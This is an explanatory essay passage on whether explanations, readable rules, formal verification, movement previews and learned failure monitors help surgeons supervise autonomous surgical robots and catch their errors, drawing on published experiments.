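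Experts had to write all these rules by hand. In *Towards inductive learning of surgical task knowledge* (2020), Meli and Fiorini tried learning some of them from a small set of human and robot executions. With other colleagues, they later used a user's corrections to refine the rules in *Inductive learning of surgical task knowledge from intra-operative expert feedback*. In their fullest version, *Inductive Learning of Robot Task Knowledge from Raw Data* (2025), the software splits recordings of the ring exercise into actions without human labels and identifies what was true before and after each one. It then searches about 10,200 candidate rules per action for those that best fit the examples.

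Three recordings were enough to learn the rules. Meli and Fiorini mention that an earlier statistical method had needed 80, all made under the same conditions. They compared the learned rules with the handwritten ones in 1,000 random situations. The average F1 score was 0.88, where 1 means that the learned rules allow exactly what the handwritten rules allow.

A simulated robot then used the learned rules under supervision. Before each action, a user either approved it or rejected it and named a better one. The software revised its rules after every rejection, typically in about three seconds. The user rejected 13 of 42 actions, so an unsupervised robot using the first set of rules would have done something useless or unsafe nearly a third of the time. After the corrections, the average score was 0.93.

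The paper prints the rules, so readers can check how they changed. At first, an arm could move to a ring only if its gripper was open and it could reach the matching peg. This was too strict, because it ruled out picking up a ring to hand it over. The corrected rule let the arm move to any ring within reach. It dropped the peg condition, but also the requirement that the gripper be open, which the handwritten rules treat as a constraint. In the typical test situation, the share of allowed moves that were correct fell from 100% to 50%, even though the overall average improved. The final rules also let an arm go to the handover point without having closed its gripper on the ring.

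People who argue for explainability hope for this kind of audit. A surgeon could read the rule "move to the handover point if you are at the ring" and ask why the robot doesn't have to be holding the ring. She could do this without a heat map or any knowledge of logic beyond the meaning of "if". From the average score, she could have learned only that performance had improved.

Behaviour trees are another readable format. The tree's end points are actions and checks, and its branches specify whether to carry them out in order or try each in turn until one works. A branch for gallbladder surgery might run "check that both tubes are clear; place three clips; cut", and the robot would stop if the check failed. In a 2015 study cited in *A Survey of Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (2020), Hu and colleagues used a behaviour tree to have the RAVEN II surgical robot destroy a simulated brain tumour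 semi-autonomously.

### What the rules leave out

Readable rules govern the choice of the next step. Something else has to see the scene and move the instruments. In Ginesi and colleagues' robot, even these parts are fairly open to inspection. The vision software separates points by colour and looks for the shape of a ring. Each movement follows an equation:

τ d*v*/d*t* = *K*(*g* − *x*) − *Dv* − *K*(*g* − *x*₀)*s* + *K f*(*s*)

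The term *K*(*g* − *x*) pulls the instrument tip from its position *x* towards the goal *g*, like a spring, and *Dv* damps the motion. The function *f*, which the researchers fitted to recordings of three people doing the exercise, gives the path its shape, and its influence fades as *s* falls towards zero. (*x*₀ is the starting point and τ sets the speed.)

None of this required a deep neural network, because the rings are rigid and brightly coloured. Ginesi and colleagues still had occasional vision errors, which they attributed to the lighting and the small size of the setup. A gallbladder is soft, wet and much the same colour as the tissue around it, so a robot that had to find the cystic duct would almost certainly rely on a trained network. The robot would also have to adjust its movements as tissue stretches and slips. Meli and Fiorini likewise do not study how movements are learned,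 and they assume somebody has already listed every relevant action and every relevant fact about the scene.

A surgeon could read and approve a planner's rule, "clip only if both tubes are clear", while an opaque model decided whether both tubes were clear. This division would still help, because surgeons can judge for themselves whether both tubes are clear in an image. They could therefore test the model on thousands of images, including some of inflamed tissue and unusual anatomy.

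Engineers may be able to go further and prove that a robot obeys such a rule. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, survey techniques for this, which they present as a response to learned policies that people find hard to interpret and that cope badly with unfamiliar situations. The engineer first states the requirement in temporal logic, a notation for what must be true and when. "Do not clip until the view is clear" becomes

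¬*clip* 𝒰 *view*

where ¬ means "not" and 𝒰 means "until". In one technique, model checking, software then explores every possible run of a simplified model of the system and either confirms the requirement or returns a run that violates it. This could give people confidence in a robot without explaining it.

To apply the formula, though, the software needs a labelling function, which decides for each state whether *view* is true. In an operation, a neural network would have to supply that label from the camera image. If the network mistook rinsed tissue for a finished dissection, the robot could clip the wrong duct and still satisfy the formula.

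## Whether explanations help people catch a system's errors

When a robot is about to clip the wrong duct, the supervising surgeon may be the last person who can stop it. An explanation helps her at that moment only if it makes her more likely to notice the mistake. Nearly all the experiments on whether explanations have this effect involve medical diagnosis or everyday tasks such as pricing apartments, so their results apply to surgical robots only by analogy.

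An explanation improves error detection if people who see it reject wrong outputs more often without rejecting more of the right ones. The second condition matters because anyone can catch every error by rejecting everything. A surgeon who stopped the robot before each clip would never let it clip the wrong duct, but she would have to place all the clips herself.

Suppose an AI system advises on 100 cases and is right in 90 of them. Without explanations, people accept 90% of the right advice and 50% of the wrong advice. With explanations, they accept 95% of the right advice and 70% of the wrong advice. Suppose also that anyone who rejects wrong advice then decides correctly, and anyone who rejects right advice decides wrongly.

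| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted, out of 90 | 81 | 85.5 |
| Wrong advice rejected, out of 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 86 | 88.5 |

These explanations would count as a success in a study that measured only correct decisions, even though people catch three errors with them and five without. People make more correct decisions with the explanations because they accept more of the system's advice, and most of it is right. If they accepted all of it without checking it, they would get 90 cases right.

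In surgery, the two kinds of mistake have very different consequences. If rejecting right advice wastes a minute and accepting wrong advice injures a patient, these explanations prevent four or five short delays but cause two more injuries.

Psychologists have a measure that separates people's ability to spot errors from their general willingness to trust:

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

Here *H* is the share of wrong advice that people reject, *F* is the share of right advice they reject, and *z* converts a share into a position on the bell-shaped normal curve. In the example, the explanations made people more trusting and also slightly worse at telling wrong advice from right, as *d*′ fell from 1.28 to 1.12.

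Asking people whether they trust or like an explanation does not measure whether it helps them catch a system's errors. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes an experiment in which 86 intensive care doctors chose doses of two drugs for 16 patients each. An AI system's suggestions strongly influenced the doses, but adding a simple ranking of the features behind a suggestion had no further influence. How useful the doctors found the explanations did not correlate with whether the explanations had changed their prescriptions.

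Much of the medical literature still relies on users' opinions of explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, rated only eight studies, or 15.7% of those it assessed, as having a low risk of bias. One of the eight was a survey in which 97 clinicians rated heat maps highly for clarity and trustworthiness. Another compared three kinds of explanation by asking 118 non-experts how well they understood them and how much they trusted and liked them.

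Other studies include no system errors to catch. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) used only cases in which the diagnostic advice was correct, a limitation the paper acknowledges. In such a study, any explanation that makes people more likely to accept the advice will appear to make them more accurate.

### Clinicians and deliberately biased models

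Sarah Jabbour and colleagues came much closer to a proper test in an experiment published in JAMA in 2023. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each participant read about patients with acute respiratory failure, reviewed their chest X-rays and laboratory results, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

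The participants first judged two cases without AI, then six with a model's predictions. For three of those six, the predictions came from an ordinary model, and for the other three, from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. About half the participants, chosen at random, also saw heat maps over the X-rays.

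| What the clinicians saw | Change from their unaided accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 percentage points |
| Ordinary model with heat maps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 points |

With the biased models, clinicians who saw heat maps did 2.3 points better than those who did not. The 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the maps may have helped a little or not at all. Even if the improvement is real, it offset only about a fifth of the damage done by the biased models.

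The maps seem to have been faithful to the model. The researchers had trained the model behind the pneumonia predictions to recognise age, and its maps highlighted bones, which become less dense with age. Clinicians know that pneumonia is in the lungs, yet some still diagnosed it in a patient who did not have it when the map highlighted bones. Jabbour thinks a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. Some participants may have taken the map as a picture of the disease, or ignored it. The accuracy figures can't distinguish these possibilities.

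This was a survey with no real patients at stake, and half of the AI predictions came from biased models, far more than any hospital would knowingly accept. Clinicians who saw a bad prediction once a month might be less alert to it. But six cases are too few for anyone to learn a model's weaknesses, and clinicians might learn them over hundreds.

Newer evidence supports the same conclusion, though none of it repeats the whole design. The 2026 imaging review describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% when a heat map was added, but this last increase was not statistically significant. In an experiment by Kücking and colleagues (2026), clinicians became more accurate when an AI system's recommendation was correct and less accurate when it was wrong. This confirms that wrong advice does harm but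 does not show whether a better explanation could prevent it.

### Models that people can read

Defenders of interpretable models could reply that a heat map is a poor explanation, and that people would catch more errors if they could see exactly how the model works. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple formula. Some could see the formula, which in its shortest version added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Others saw only the price it produced. Everyone saw the same apartments and predicted prices.

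The researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms to test whether people would correct a large mistake. The formula does not adjust for this unusual combination, so it sets the price far too high.

In the first experiment, people who saw the short formula best predicted the price it would give for a new apartment. But people who could see a formula stayed closer to the inflated price than people who could not. The result was the same in a second experiment, in which the researchers divided the prices by ten in case New York prices had confused people.

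In the third experiment, people estimated the price of every apartment before they saw the model at all, and those who then saw the formula were no worse at correcting its mistake. In the fourth experiment, the model came first again, but some people also saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Seeing the formula again made people worse at correcting the price if they got no warning. People who saw the warning corrected the price more, and seeing the formula made no significant difference for them.

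Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the apartment. They suggest that decision-makers give their own judgment first, and that software flag unusual cases and hide the model's workings until someone asks for them.

The readable formula was useful only to the researchers. They designed the three-bathroom apartment after noticing how much each bathroom added to the formula's price. They had time to study the formula and were looking for a way to make it fail, while the participants were trying to price a series of apartments. This fits the pneumonia case, in which researchers found the asthma rule by reading a model at their desks. Readable models may well be better for audits and still not help anyone who has to decide in the moment.

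The participants pricing apartments were laypeople, and a surgeon knows far more about gallbladders than most people know about property. A surgeon might notice an abnormal artery whatever else was on the screen, but would have far less time than the participants did.

### Shortcuts that nobody has mentioned

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations reveal shortcuts that nobody already suspects. They built image classifiers that relied on shortcuts. For example, they pasted a hospital's tag onto the hand X-rays of every child who had not reached puberty, and a network trained to judge bone age learned to rely on the tag. They confirmed this by adding the tag to other children's X-rays and counting how often the network switched its answer to "pre-puberty". They counted a model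 as relying on a shortcut if it switched more than 85% of the time, and as sound if it switched less than 10%.

They then asked 200 people to rate, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. About half had trained a machine-learning model before, and only some knew that the classifier might rely on a shortcut. Participants saw either no explanation or one of three kinds: a heat map, a list of the training images that had most influenced the output, or a concept test, which measures how much the output depends on a feature named in advance. The table gives the median ratings.

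| Explanation | Sound model, no hint | Sound model, hint | Shortcut model, no hint | Shortcut model, hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept test | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Among people who had no hint, explanations of any kind lowered the median rating of the shortcut model from 4 to 3. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and people who saw influential training images also gave the sound model a 3, so they were no better at telling the two apart. The only group to reject the shortcut model had both the hint and the concept test, which require someone to have already thought of the shortcut.

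Adebayo and colleagues also found that heat maps gave false alarms, often highlighting the hospital tag even when the network did not use it. A surgeon who had heard that robots sometimes respond to shining tissue could see the shine highlighted and reject a sound policy. The maps were also poor at revealing a network's reliance on a blurred background, even when the researchers knew about the blur. Shine spread across wet tissue may be more like a blur than a tag in the corner, so the maps may be poor at revealing reliance on it too.

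*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this, arguing that some post-hoc explanations may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts. It proposes a score for comparing very different explanation methods on this task. If a method scores well, its explanations contain useful information about the shortcut, but a person would still have to notice and understand it.

### Explanations that people can check

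Some experiments have found clear benefits, and *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) offers a theory of why. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. In their main example, an AI system's answer is that there is a way through a maze, and its explanation is a line drawn from the entrance to the exit. Anyone can check whether the line crosses a wall, which is much quicker than solving the maze.

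Many mathematical problems have solutions that may take a very long time to find but are quick to check. Psychologists have observed something similar in groups, where a member who has solved a mathematical puzzle can usually convince the others because she can demonstrate that her answer is right.

Checking an explanation can show that the explanation is wrong without showing that the system's answer is wrong. If the line marking a suggested route through a maze crosses a wall, there may still be another way through.

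On this theory, it hardly matters whether an explanation is faithful. The line through the maze is just as easy to check whatever method the AI system used to find it. A faithful list of the features behind a prediction, however, may leave a person unable to tell whether the prediction is true. An investigator who wants to know why a robot injured someone needs a faithful explanation, but a surgeon about to allow a clip mainly needs to know whether it is on the right tube.

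Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people verify the AI system's answer and whether people and the AI together did better than either alone. In all five cases where the explanation allowed verification, the combination did better. In 21 of the other 24, it did not. In the remaining three it did, but people shown only the AI's answers and confidence, without explanations, also did better than either alone, so the explanations may have added nothing.

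This split may be too neat. Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification, and they admit that verifiability is a matter of degree. The successes also came from mazes, trivia and questions about texts, where a right answer is easy to recognise. The evidence would be stronger if someone used the theory to correctly predict the results of new experiments.

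The theory fits Jabbour's results. A patch of colour over the bones didn't let clinicians check whether a patient had pneumonia. It could have given them a reason to distrust the prediction, but they would have had to work out that reason themselves and then make the diagnosis unaided.

The theory fits the apartment experiments less completely. As it predicts, the formula did not help people find the right price. The warning about bedrooms and bathrooms did help, although it gave them no way to verify a price either, because it made them look again at the apartment. Information that draws attention to an unusual case can help people catch errors without explaining the model or proving the answer.

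Fok and Weld's theory does not cover the experiment on dog breeds, in which people had to judge a whole model. They exclude auditing and debugging, and accept that faithful explanations may be useful for those tasks.

The closest surgical equivalent of the line through the maze would be an outline that follows a tube from the proposed clip to the gallbladder, which the surgeon could check against the tissue. The line is useful because checking it is much quicker than solving the maze. When the anatomy is well dissected, a surgeon can identify the duct at a glance, so the outline would save her little time. When the tissue is inflamed and she would most like help, she may be unable to tell whether the outline is right. The outline would help in cases between these extremes, and nobody knows how common those are.

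### Relying too much on the machine

The editorial *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* (Vaishya and Vaish, 2026) distinguishes two mistakes people make when they rely too much on automation. An error of commission is following a wrong recommendation, and an error of omission is failing to act because the machine gave no warning.

The experiments on diagnosis and apartments mostly concern errors of commission, because participants always had a recommendation to accept or reject. A supervising surgeon is at least as likely to make an error of omission, because SRT-H continues unless someone intervenes, and she can allow a wrong clip by doing nothing.

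Expertise may not help a surgeon catch a system's errors. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022) cites research in which experts thought less of advice from an AI system than non-experts did, but made about as many errors when the advice was wrong.

Vaishya and Vaish recommend that trainees reach their own diagnosis before they see the machine's. The same remedy worked in the third apartment experiment. A surgeon could adopt it for the few irreversible steps, for example by pointing out the tube she would clip before the robot indicates its choice. She could not do this for every small movement, because the robot would have to stop and wait each time.

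They also warn that people may lose the skills they need to catch errors. They cite evidence that doctors who had used AI assistance during colonoscopies found fewer precancerous growths when they went back to working without it. A surgeon who spent years watching robots remove gallbladders might similarly become worse at recognising a bad dissection. Explanations would not help her much if she no longer knew what a good dissection looked like.

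### Explaining what went wrong with a robot

Experiments with robots are more encouraging, though they test whether explanations help people fix a failure once it is apparent. Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2020), in *Explainable AI for System Failures*, showed 45 people videos of a simulated household robot that got stuck while fetching things such as a milk carton. One group received no explanation. Another learned which action had failed, such as detecting the carton. A third also learned the cause, such as something hiding the carton from view. The third group chose the right remedy significantly more often than either other group.

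In a larger study, *Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (2021), the same researchers also varied whether the explanation mentioned the robot's last successful step. They analysed the answers of 70 non-experts in five groups. People improved most at identifying the failure when the explanation gave both the cause and that step. The evidence that they also chose better remedies was weaker.

The researchers then trained a network to write such explanations from data about the robot's state. In a test with 41 people, its explanations worked about as well as handwritten ones, even though the network was trained on kitchen scenes and tested on office scenes. This result may slightly overstate the network's performance, because the team had picked the best of ten trained networks based on how they performed on the same office scenes.

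Explanations were especially valuable for invisible failures, such as a faulty motor or a robot that had lost track of its position. People could not check these explanations against the picture, but the explanations helped because they were true. Nobody in these studies received a deliberately false explanation, so the results do not show whether people would have noticed one. In Jabbour's experiment, too, clinicians did best with explanations from a model that was usually right.

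The household robot had also stopped by the time anyone saw an explanation, so people knew something was wrong. If a surgical robot stopped and reported that it couldn't find the cystic duct, an explanation of this kind could help the surgeon decide whether to clean the camera, move the tissue or take over. A robot that mistook the common bile duct for the cystic duct would not stop or explain the error, because it would not have detected a failure.

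To notice such a mistake, a person has to know what the robot should be doing. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, a thesis by Narayan (2025), borrowed a method from mathematics teaching in which pupils find and correct mistakes in worked answers. Its 39 participants were taught how two simulated robots moved around a grid. One robot delivered packages and avoided mud, and the other could pick up a skateboard to save energy. After some demonstrations, one group predicted the robot's path in new situations, and a second group also explained their predictions. A third group saw a wrong path, based on a mistake common among earlier learners, and had to explain and correct it.

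The results supported none of the study's six hypotheses. Between a same-day test and another 24 to 36 hours later, the second and third groups improved slightly while the first got worse, but the differences were not statistically significant. Only 30 people took the later test, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit.

Even if the method worked, it would teach people to predict what a robot will do, not to recognize when it is wrong. The people who best predicted the apartment formula's output were no better at correcting its mistake. The method would also be hard to apply to a policy like SRT-H's. Narayan could choose instructive examples because each grid robot had a known list of rewards and penalties, such as a penalty for crossing mud, whereas a policy trained by imitation has no such list.

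Studies of explainable AI with surgeons or medical students tend to address questions other than error detection. In *Explainable AI for Automated User-specific Feedback in Surgical Skill Acquisition*, Gomez, Seenivasan and colleagues (2025) studied only 12 medical students, who stitched a practice pad. Some received feedback on how their hand movements differed from those of experts, while others watched an ordinary expert video. The feedback group did not improve significantly more than the video group. The software explained the students' technique, so the study has little bearing on whether they could catch a robot's mistakes.

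No published experiment appears to have measured whether surgeons catch more of a learned surgical policy's errors when they see explanations. Asking surgeons what they want a robot to explain would help designers, but it could not replace such an experiment, because the intensive care doctors' opinions revealed little about their behaviour.

Researchers could use recordings to test, without risk to patients, whether explanations help surgeons catch a robot's errors. Surgeons would watch a robot approach the cystic duct, and in a few recordings the robot would put the clip applier on the wrong tube. Half the surgeons would also see explanations. The researchers would count how often each surgeon called a stop before the jaws closed, and how often they did so when nothing was wrong.

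By a standard calculation, researchers would need about 90 wrong approaches by the robot in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 70% in the share of errors caught, and more if each surgeon judged several. If the robot went wrong only once in a hundred approaches, each group would need about 9,000 recordings. The researchers would almost certainly have to make errors more common than in an operating room, and surgeons who expect errors probably watch more closely.

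## Explanations a surgeon can act on during an operation

A surgeon supervising a robot can prevent a mistake only if she anticipates it, and the information she needs depends on the mistake. The robot may have misidentified the anatomy and be about to clip the common bile duct. It may be on the wrong step, about to cut the cystic duct when only two of the three clips are on. It may be positioning its jaws badly, so that they will close on only half of the correct tube. Or the scene may be unlike anything in the training recordings, because a vessel has bled over the lens.

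Each kind of error calls for a different display. For unfamiliar scenes, the display is a failure alarm, which signals that the robot's execution no longer resembles successful executions.

| Error | Display | How software produces it | Warning | What it misses | Does it explain the action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong anatomy | Labels over the camera image | A network colours the structures it recognises | From the moment the tubes are in view | Hidden structures, and where the robot is heading | No, unless the policy uses the labels |
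| Wrong step | The sub-task instruction | The policy's upper network outputs it | A few seconds | The right step on the wrong tube | In part: it names the step but gives no reason |
| Wrong movement | The path ahead, or a predicted video | Software draws the planned or requested movements | About two seconds for a policy like SRT-H, longer for a robot that plans first | A neat clip on the wrong tube | No |
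| Unfamiliar scene | A failure alarm | Software compares the run with successful ones | Often none, since many alarms sound after the failure begins | Errors that look like success | No |

Most of these displays let the surgeon check an action but don't show what produced it. That is enough if she only wants to stop the robot, but not if she wants to correct it and let it continue. A new sub-task instruction can change what SRT-H does, but correcting a label on the screen would have no effect unless the policy also used the labels. A surgeon who didn't know this might relabel the tube and expect the clip applier to turn around.

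### Labels on the anatomy

Engineers can train a network to label a gallbladder scene using images in which surgeons have outlined the cystic duct, the artery and other structures. The network then colours those structures in each new frame. The surgeon sees the labels before the robot moves, so she can disagree with one before any instrument is near the duct.

Software can also lay a scan over the surgeon's view of the patient. *Image-Guided Surgery* (2025) describes surgeons doing this in spine and skull-base operations, using a headset that displays images and plans aligned with the patient's anatomy. Bone keeps its shape between the scan and the operation, but an earlier scan of a gallbladder would soon stop matching because the organ changes shape as soon as someone pulls on it.

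Software also cannot fill in a patient's anatomy from a textbook. O'Sullivan, Leonard and colleagues (2020), in *Operational framework and training standard requirements for AI-empowered robotic surgery*, point out that arteries differ so much between people that they can challenge many anatomists. They suggest giving cadavers a contrast agent and imaging them to find where their anatomy differs from the textbook. They also propose fluorescence as a way for robots to identify tissue, and mention a team that used a fluorescent tracer with a da Vinci robot in patients. A tracer would be valuable because its glow is a physical signal from the tissue and doesn't depend on how a network interprets the image.

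That separation is important because a labelling network and a policy may fail on the same patients. Suppose the policy chooses the wrong tube in 1% of operations and the labels are wrong in 2%. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong in one operation out of 5,000. If inflamed tissue caused all the errors, both could be wrong in one out of 100, and the labels would match the robot's choice every time it made a mistake. A surgeon should therefore take a disagreement between the label and the robot seriously but not be much reassured by agreement.

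### The next step in words

The sub-task instruction is the easiest explanation to display because SRT-H already outputs it. A surgeon who reads "cut the duct" but sees only two clips knows the robot is on the wrong step.

The recordings used to train SRT-H average about four seconds per task, so at that pace the surgeon would have only a few seconds to react between the phrase appearing and the scissors closing. The robot could instead announce a step and wait for her to agree, much as SRT-H did during training. Software could also count the clips and block the scissors until there were three, provided it could reliably recognise a properly closed clip.

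The phrase "clip the duct" does not help prevent the bile-duct injury, because it could refer to either duct. Engineers could train the upper network to output a more specific phrase, such as "clip the tube that enters the gallbladder". But the extra words would be informative only if the lower network had learned to act on them.

### Previews of a movement

A surgeon can check a planned path before the robot follows it, as she does with STAR's stitches. *Visual Attention Based Cognitive Human-Robot Collaboration for Pedicle Screw Placement* (2024) describes a headset for spinal operations that lets the surgeon check the path while she guides the drill. It displays an enlarged, translucent model of the vertebrae, built from a CT scan. The screw's planned path appears as a transparent blue cylinder and the drill's real position as a white model, so she can see at once if the drill leaves the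 cylinder.

A learned policy has no such cylinder, but it does output its next movements. If it requests displacements Δ*p*₁, Δ*p*₂ and so on from the current position *p*₀, the instrument tip should be at

*p*ₖ = *p*₀ + Δ*p*₁ + … + Δ*p*ₖ

after *k* steps. Software could draw these positions over the camera image as a faint second instrument moving ahead of the real one. Richter, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Augmented Reality Predictive Displays to Help Mitigate the Effects of Delayed Telesurgery*, built a similar display for the da Vinci and tested it with ten people. It was for remote surgery, where the picture reaches the surgeon late, so it showed her where her own commands would take the instruments. The same kind of drawing could show where a policy's commands would take them.

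Long, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Augmented Reality in Robotic Surgery*, came closer to displaying what software had learned. Their software learned from expert demonstrations how to move pegs in a training exercise, then drew a three-dimensional path for a trainee to follow in the da Vinci's view, with a text hint. The trainee made the movements herself and could ignore a bad path, but if a robot were following the path, she would have to notice that it was bad and step in.

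SRT-H produces about two seconds of movement at a time, so a preview of its path could show only that far ahead. If the applier moves at 10 millimetres a second and the tube is 50 millimetres away, the preview won't show the applier reaching the tube until the applier has already moved 30 millimetres. The robot could wait before each movement to give the surgeon longer to look, but it would then be acting on an older image, and the tissue might have moved in the meantime.

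A drawn path also leaves out how the tissue will respond. If a grasper pulls on the gallbladder, the ducts move too, and the applier may arrive where a duct used to be. A predicted video could show this. *SurgCast* (2026) describes a model that takes the robot's planned commands, predicts where the main points of each instrument will be, and generates a video from those predictions. The model is meant to show visibly different movements for different commands from the same starting view, so people can see the consequences before the robot acts.

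A preview video is useful only if it matches what the robot will do. Bao and colleagues warn that a separate video model can generate a plausible future without representing the actions that would lead to it, so they use a single model to produce both the video and the actions. *KineState-SWAM* (2026) also keeps a running record of how the instruments and the scene have interacted, updates it using the robot's known geometry, and bases both the next action and the video on it. Sharing a model should make the video and the movement more likely to agree, but it can't guarantee that real tissue will behave as it does in the video. For example, if nearly all the training videos show clips being placed cleanly, the model may show a clean placement when the real clip is about to slip.

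Even a perfect preview would only show the surgeon a clip closing around a tube, and she would still have to recognise which tube it was. A preview is therefore much more useful when overlaid on labelled anatomy.

### An alarm trained on successes

A surgeon can check a label, a phrase or a path only while she is looking at it. An alarm can attract her attention when she is looking elsewhere, but its makers cannot list everything that might go wrong in a patient, and they have few recordings of failures to train it on. The monitor in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026), called FoMo-FD, therefore learns only from successes.

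The monitor first learns how the camera picture normally changes. A general-purpose image network and a second, smaller network reduce each frame to a grid of 2,048 numbers. A third network, the world model, receives four successive frames in this form and the next four movements that the policy commanded, and learns which frames normally follow those movements. If the robot is commanded to lift a needle, for example, the needle should rise with the jaws.

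The world model learns by a method called flow matching. During training, software pairs the real next picture *x*₁ with a set of random numbers *x*₀ and considers points on the straight line between them:

*x*_τ = (1 − τ)*x*₀ + τ*x*₁

As τ goes from 0 to 1, the point moves from noise to picture at the velocity *x*₁ − *x*₀. The network learns to predict this velocity from the point's position, the earlier frames and the commanded movements. After training, it can turn random noise into a plausible next picture.

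FoMo-FD runs this process backwards. It starts with the picture the camera actually recorded and follows the learned velocities back to a point *x̂*₀ among the noise. The score is

*r* = ‖*x̂*₀ / σ‖²

where σ is the spread of the noise used in training. A normal picture should lead back to a point about as far from the centre as random noise usually is. An abnormal one tends to end up further out, which gives it a higher score. If the jaws rise and the needle stays on the tissue, the score should go up, although neither the jaws nor the needle would look strange in a single photograph.

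Knowing the commanded movements helps the model detect failures, because the same picture can be normal after one command and abnormal after another. When Huang and colleagues removed the commands from the model, the share of failures it detected with a camera near the instrument's wrist fell from 95.6% to 83.4%.

The monitor also needs a threshold above which the alarm sounds. The team lets the policy carry out the task successfully *N* times, notes the highest score in each run, and sorts these peaks from smallest to largest. For a false-alarm limit α, the threshold is the peak in position

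⌈(*N* + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 19 runs and a limit of 10%, this is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest peak.

If a new successful run is of the same kind as the other 19, its peak is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all the peaks are ranked from lowest to highest. The alarm sounds only if the new peak ranks 19th or 20th, which has a 2 in 20, or 10%, chance of happening. Huang and colleagues set a stricter limit of 5%, which makes the threshold the largest of the 19 peaks. A limit of 1% would require at least 99 successful runs.

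This limit applies only to false alarms, not to failures the monitor misses. It also holds only if future successful runs resemble the ones used to set the threshold. If those 19 runs were on healthy gallbladders and the next patient's is badly inflamed, the alarm could sound throughout a successful operation.

### How well the alarm worked

Huang and colleagues tested FoMo-FD on four tasks. A simulated robot picked up a needle and placed a ring over a post, and a physical da Vinci Research Kit pulled back synthetic tissue and inserted a shunt, a small tube. One operator recorded all the demonstrations. The test set contained 80 successful runs and 320 failures of 20 kinds. The policy made 90 of the failures without interference, and the team caused the other 230, for example by opening the gripper, holding the tissue in place, freezing the camera or painting blood onto the image.

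With the wrist camera, the monitor detected 306 of the 320 failures (95.6%) and gave false alarms in two of the 80 successes (2.5%). Two false alarms are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and a standard calculation shows it could be anywhere from under 1% to almost 9%. When the team trained the model four times from different random starting points, the detection rate averaged 93.4% and the false alarm rate averaged 4.7%.

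The results were worse for the failures that most resemble a misplaced clip. The monitor detected 98.7% of the failures the team had caused, but only 87.8% of those the policy had made by itself. It detected 82% of positioning errors, including only 13 of 20 cases in which the robot misaligned the ring with the post. With a fixed camera further away, it detected 46.2% of all failures. An endoscope's view is probably more like the fixed camera's, so a surgical team might need a camera on the instrument to get the higher detection rates.

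The alarm sounded an average of 0.98 seconds after the failure began. The delay was 0.07 seconds for blood painted on the image and 3.44 seconds when the needle started in an unusual place. The simulation ran at about a fifth of real speed, so its delays are hard to compare with those in an operation. The average for the physical robot alone works out at just under 0.9 seconds.

Surgeons' trust in the alarm would depend on how often the robot fails. Suppose it fails in 20 of 1,000 tasks. At the wrist-camera rates, the alarm would sound in about 19 of the failures and in 24 or 25 of the 980 successes, so more than half of the alarms would be false. If each of the 17 tasks in SRT-H's procedure had an independent 2.5% chance of a false alarm, about one in three flawless operations would have at least one false alarm.

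The alarm does not show what is wrong. A dropped needle and a frozen camera both raise the score above the threshold, but in the first case the surgeon should look for the needle, and in the second she can't trust the picture.

The monitor could also miss the bile-duct injury, because a robot that smoothly clips the wrong tube produces much the same visual changes as one that clips the right tube. Unusual anatomy may not raise the score either, because the monitor compares each picture with the ones just before it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the score may be weakened if those earlier pictures are already abnormal, and they suggest adding a second monitor that checks whether each picture is unusual in itself.

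### Monitors that measure doubt or use words

Another approach is to measure how uncertain the policy is. Thompson, Koe and colleagues (2025), in *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification*, trained five networks on the same data from different random starting points. Given the shape of a piece of tissue and the shape it should have, each network proposed a movement. The robot made the average movement, and the software measured the disagreement:

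Var(*p̂*) = (1/5) Σ ‖*p̂*ᵢ − *p̂*‖²

Here *p̂*ᵢ is the change of position that network *i* proposed, and *p̂* is the average across the networks. These networks learned from random movements in a simulator rather than from human demonstrations.

The amount of disagreement predicted failure poorly. The change in disagreement after the first step predicted it much better, because disagreement tended to fall further when the robot was going to succeed. If it didn't fall enough, the robot prompted a person to take over while most of the movement was still to come.

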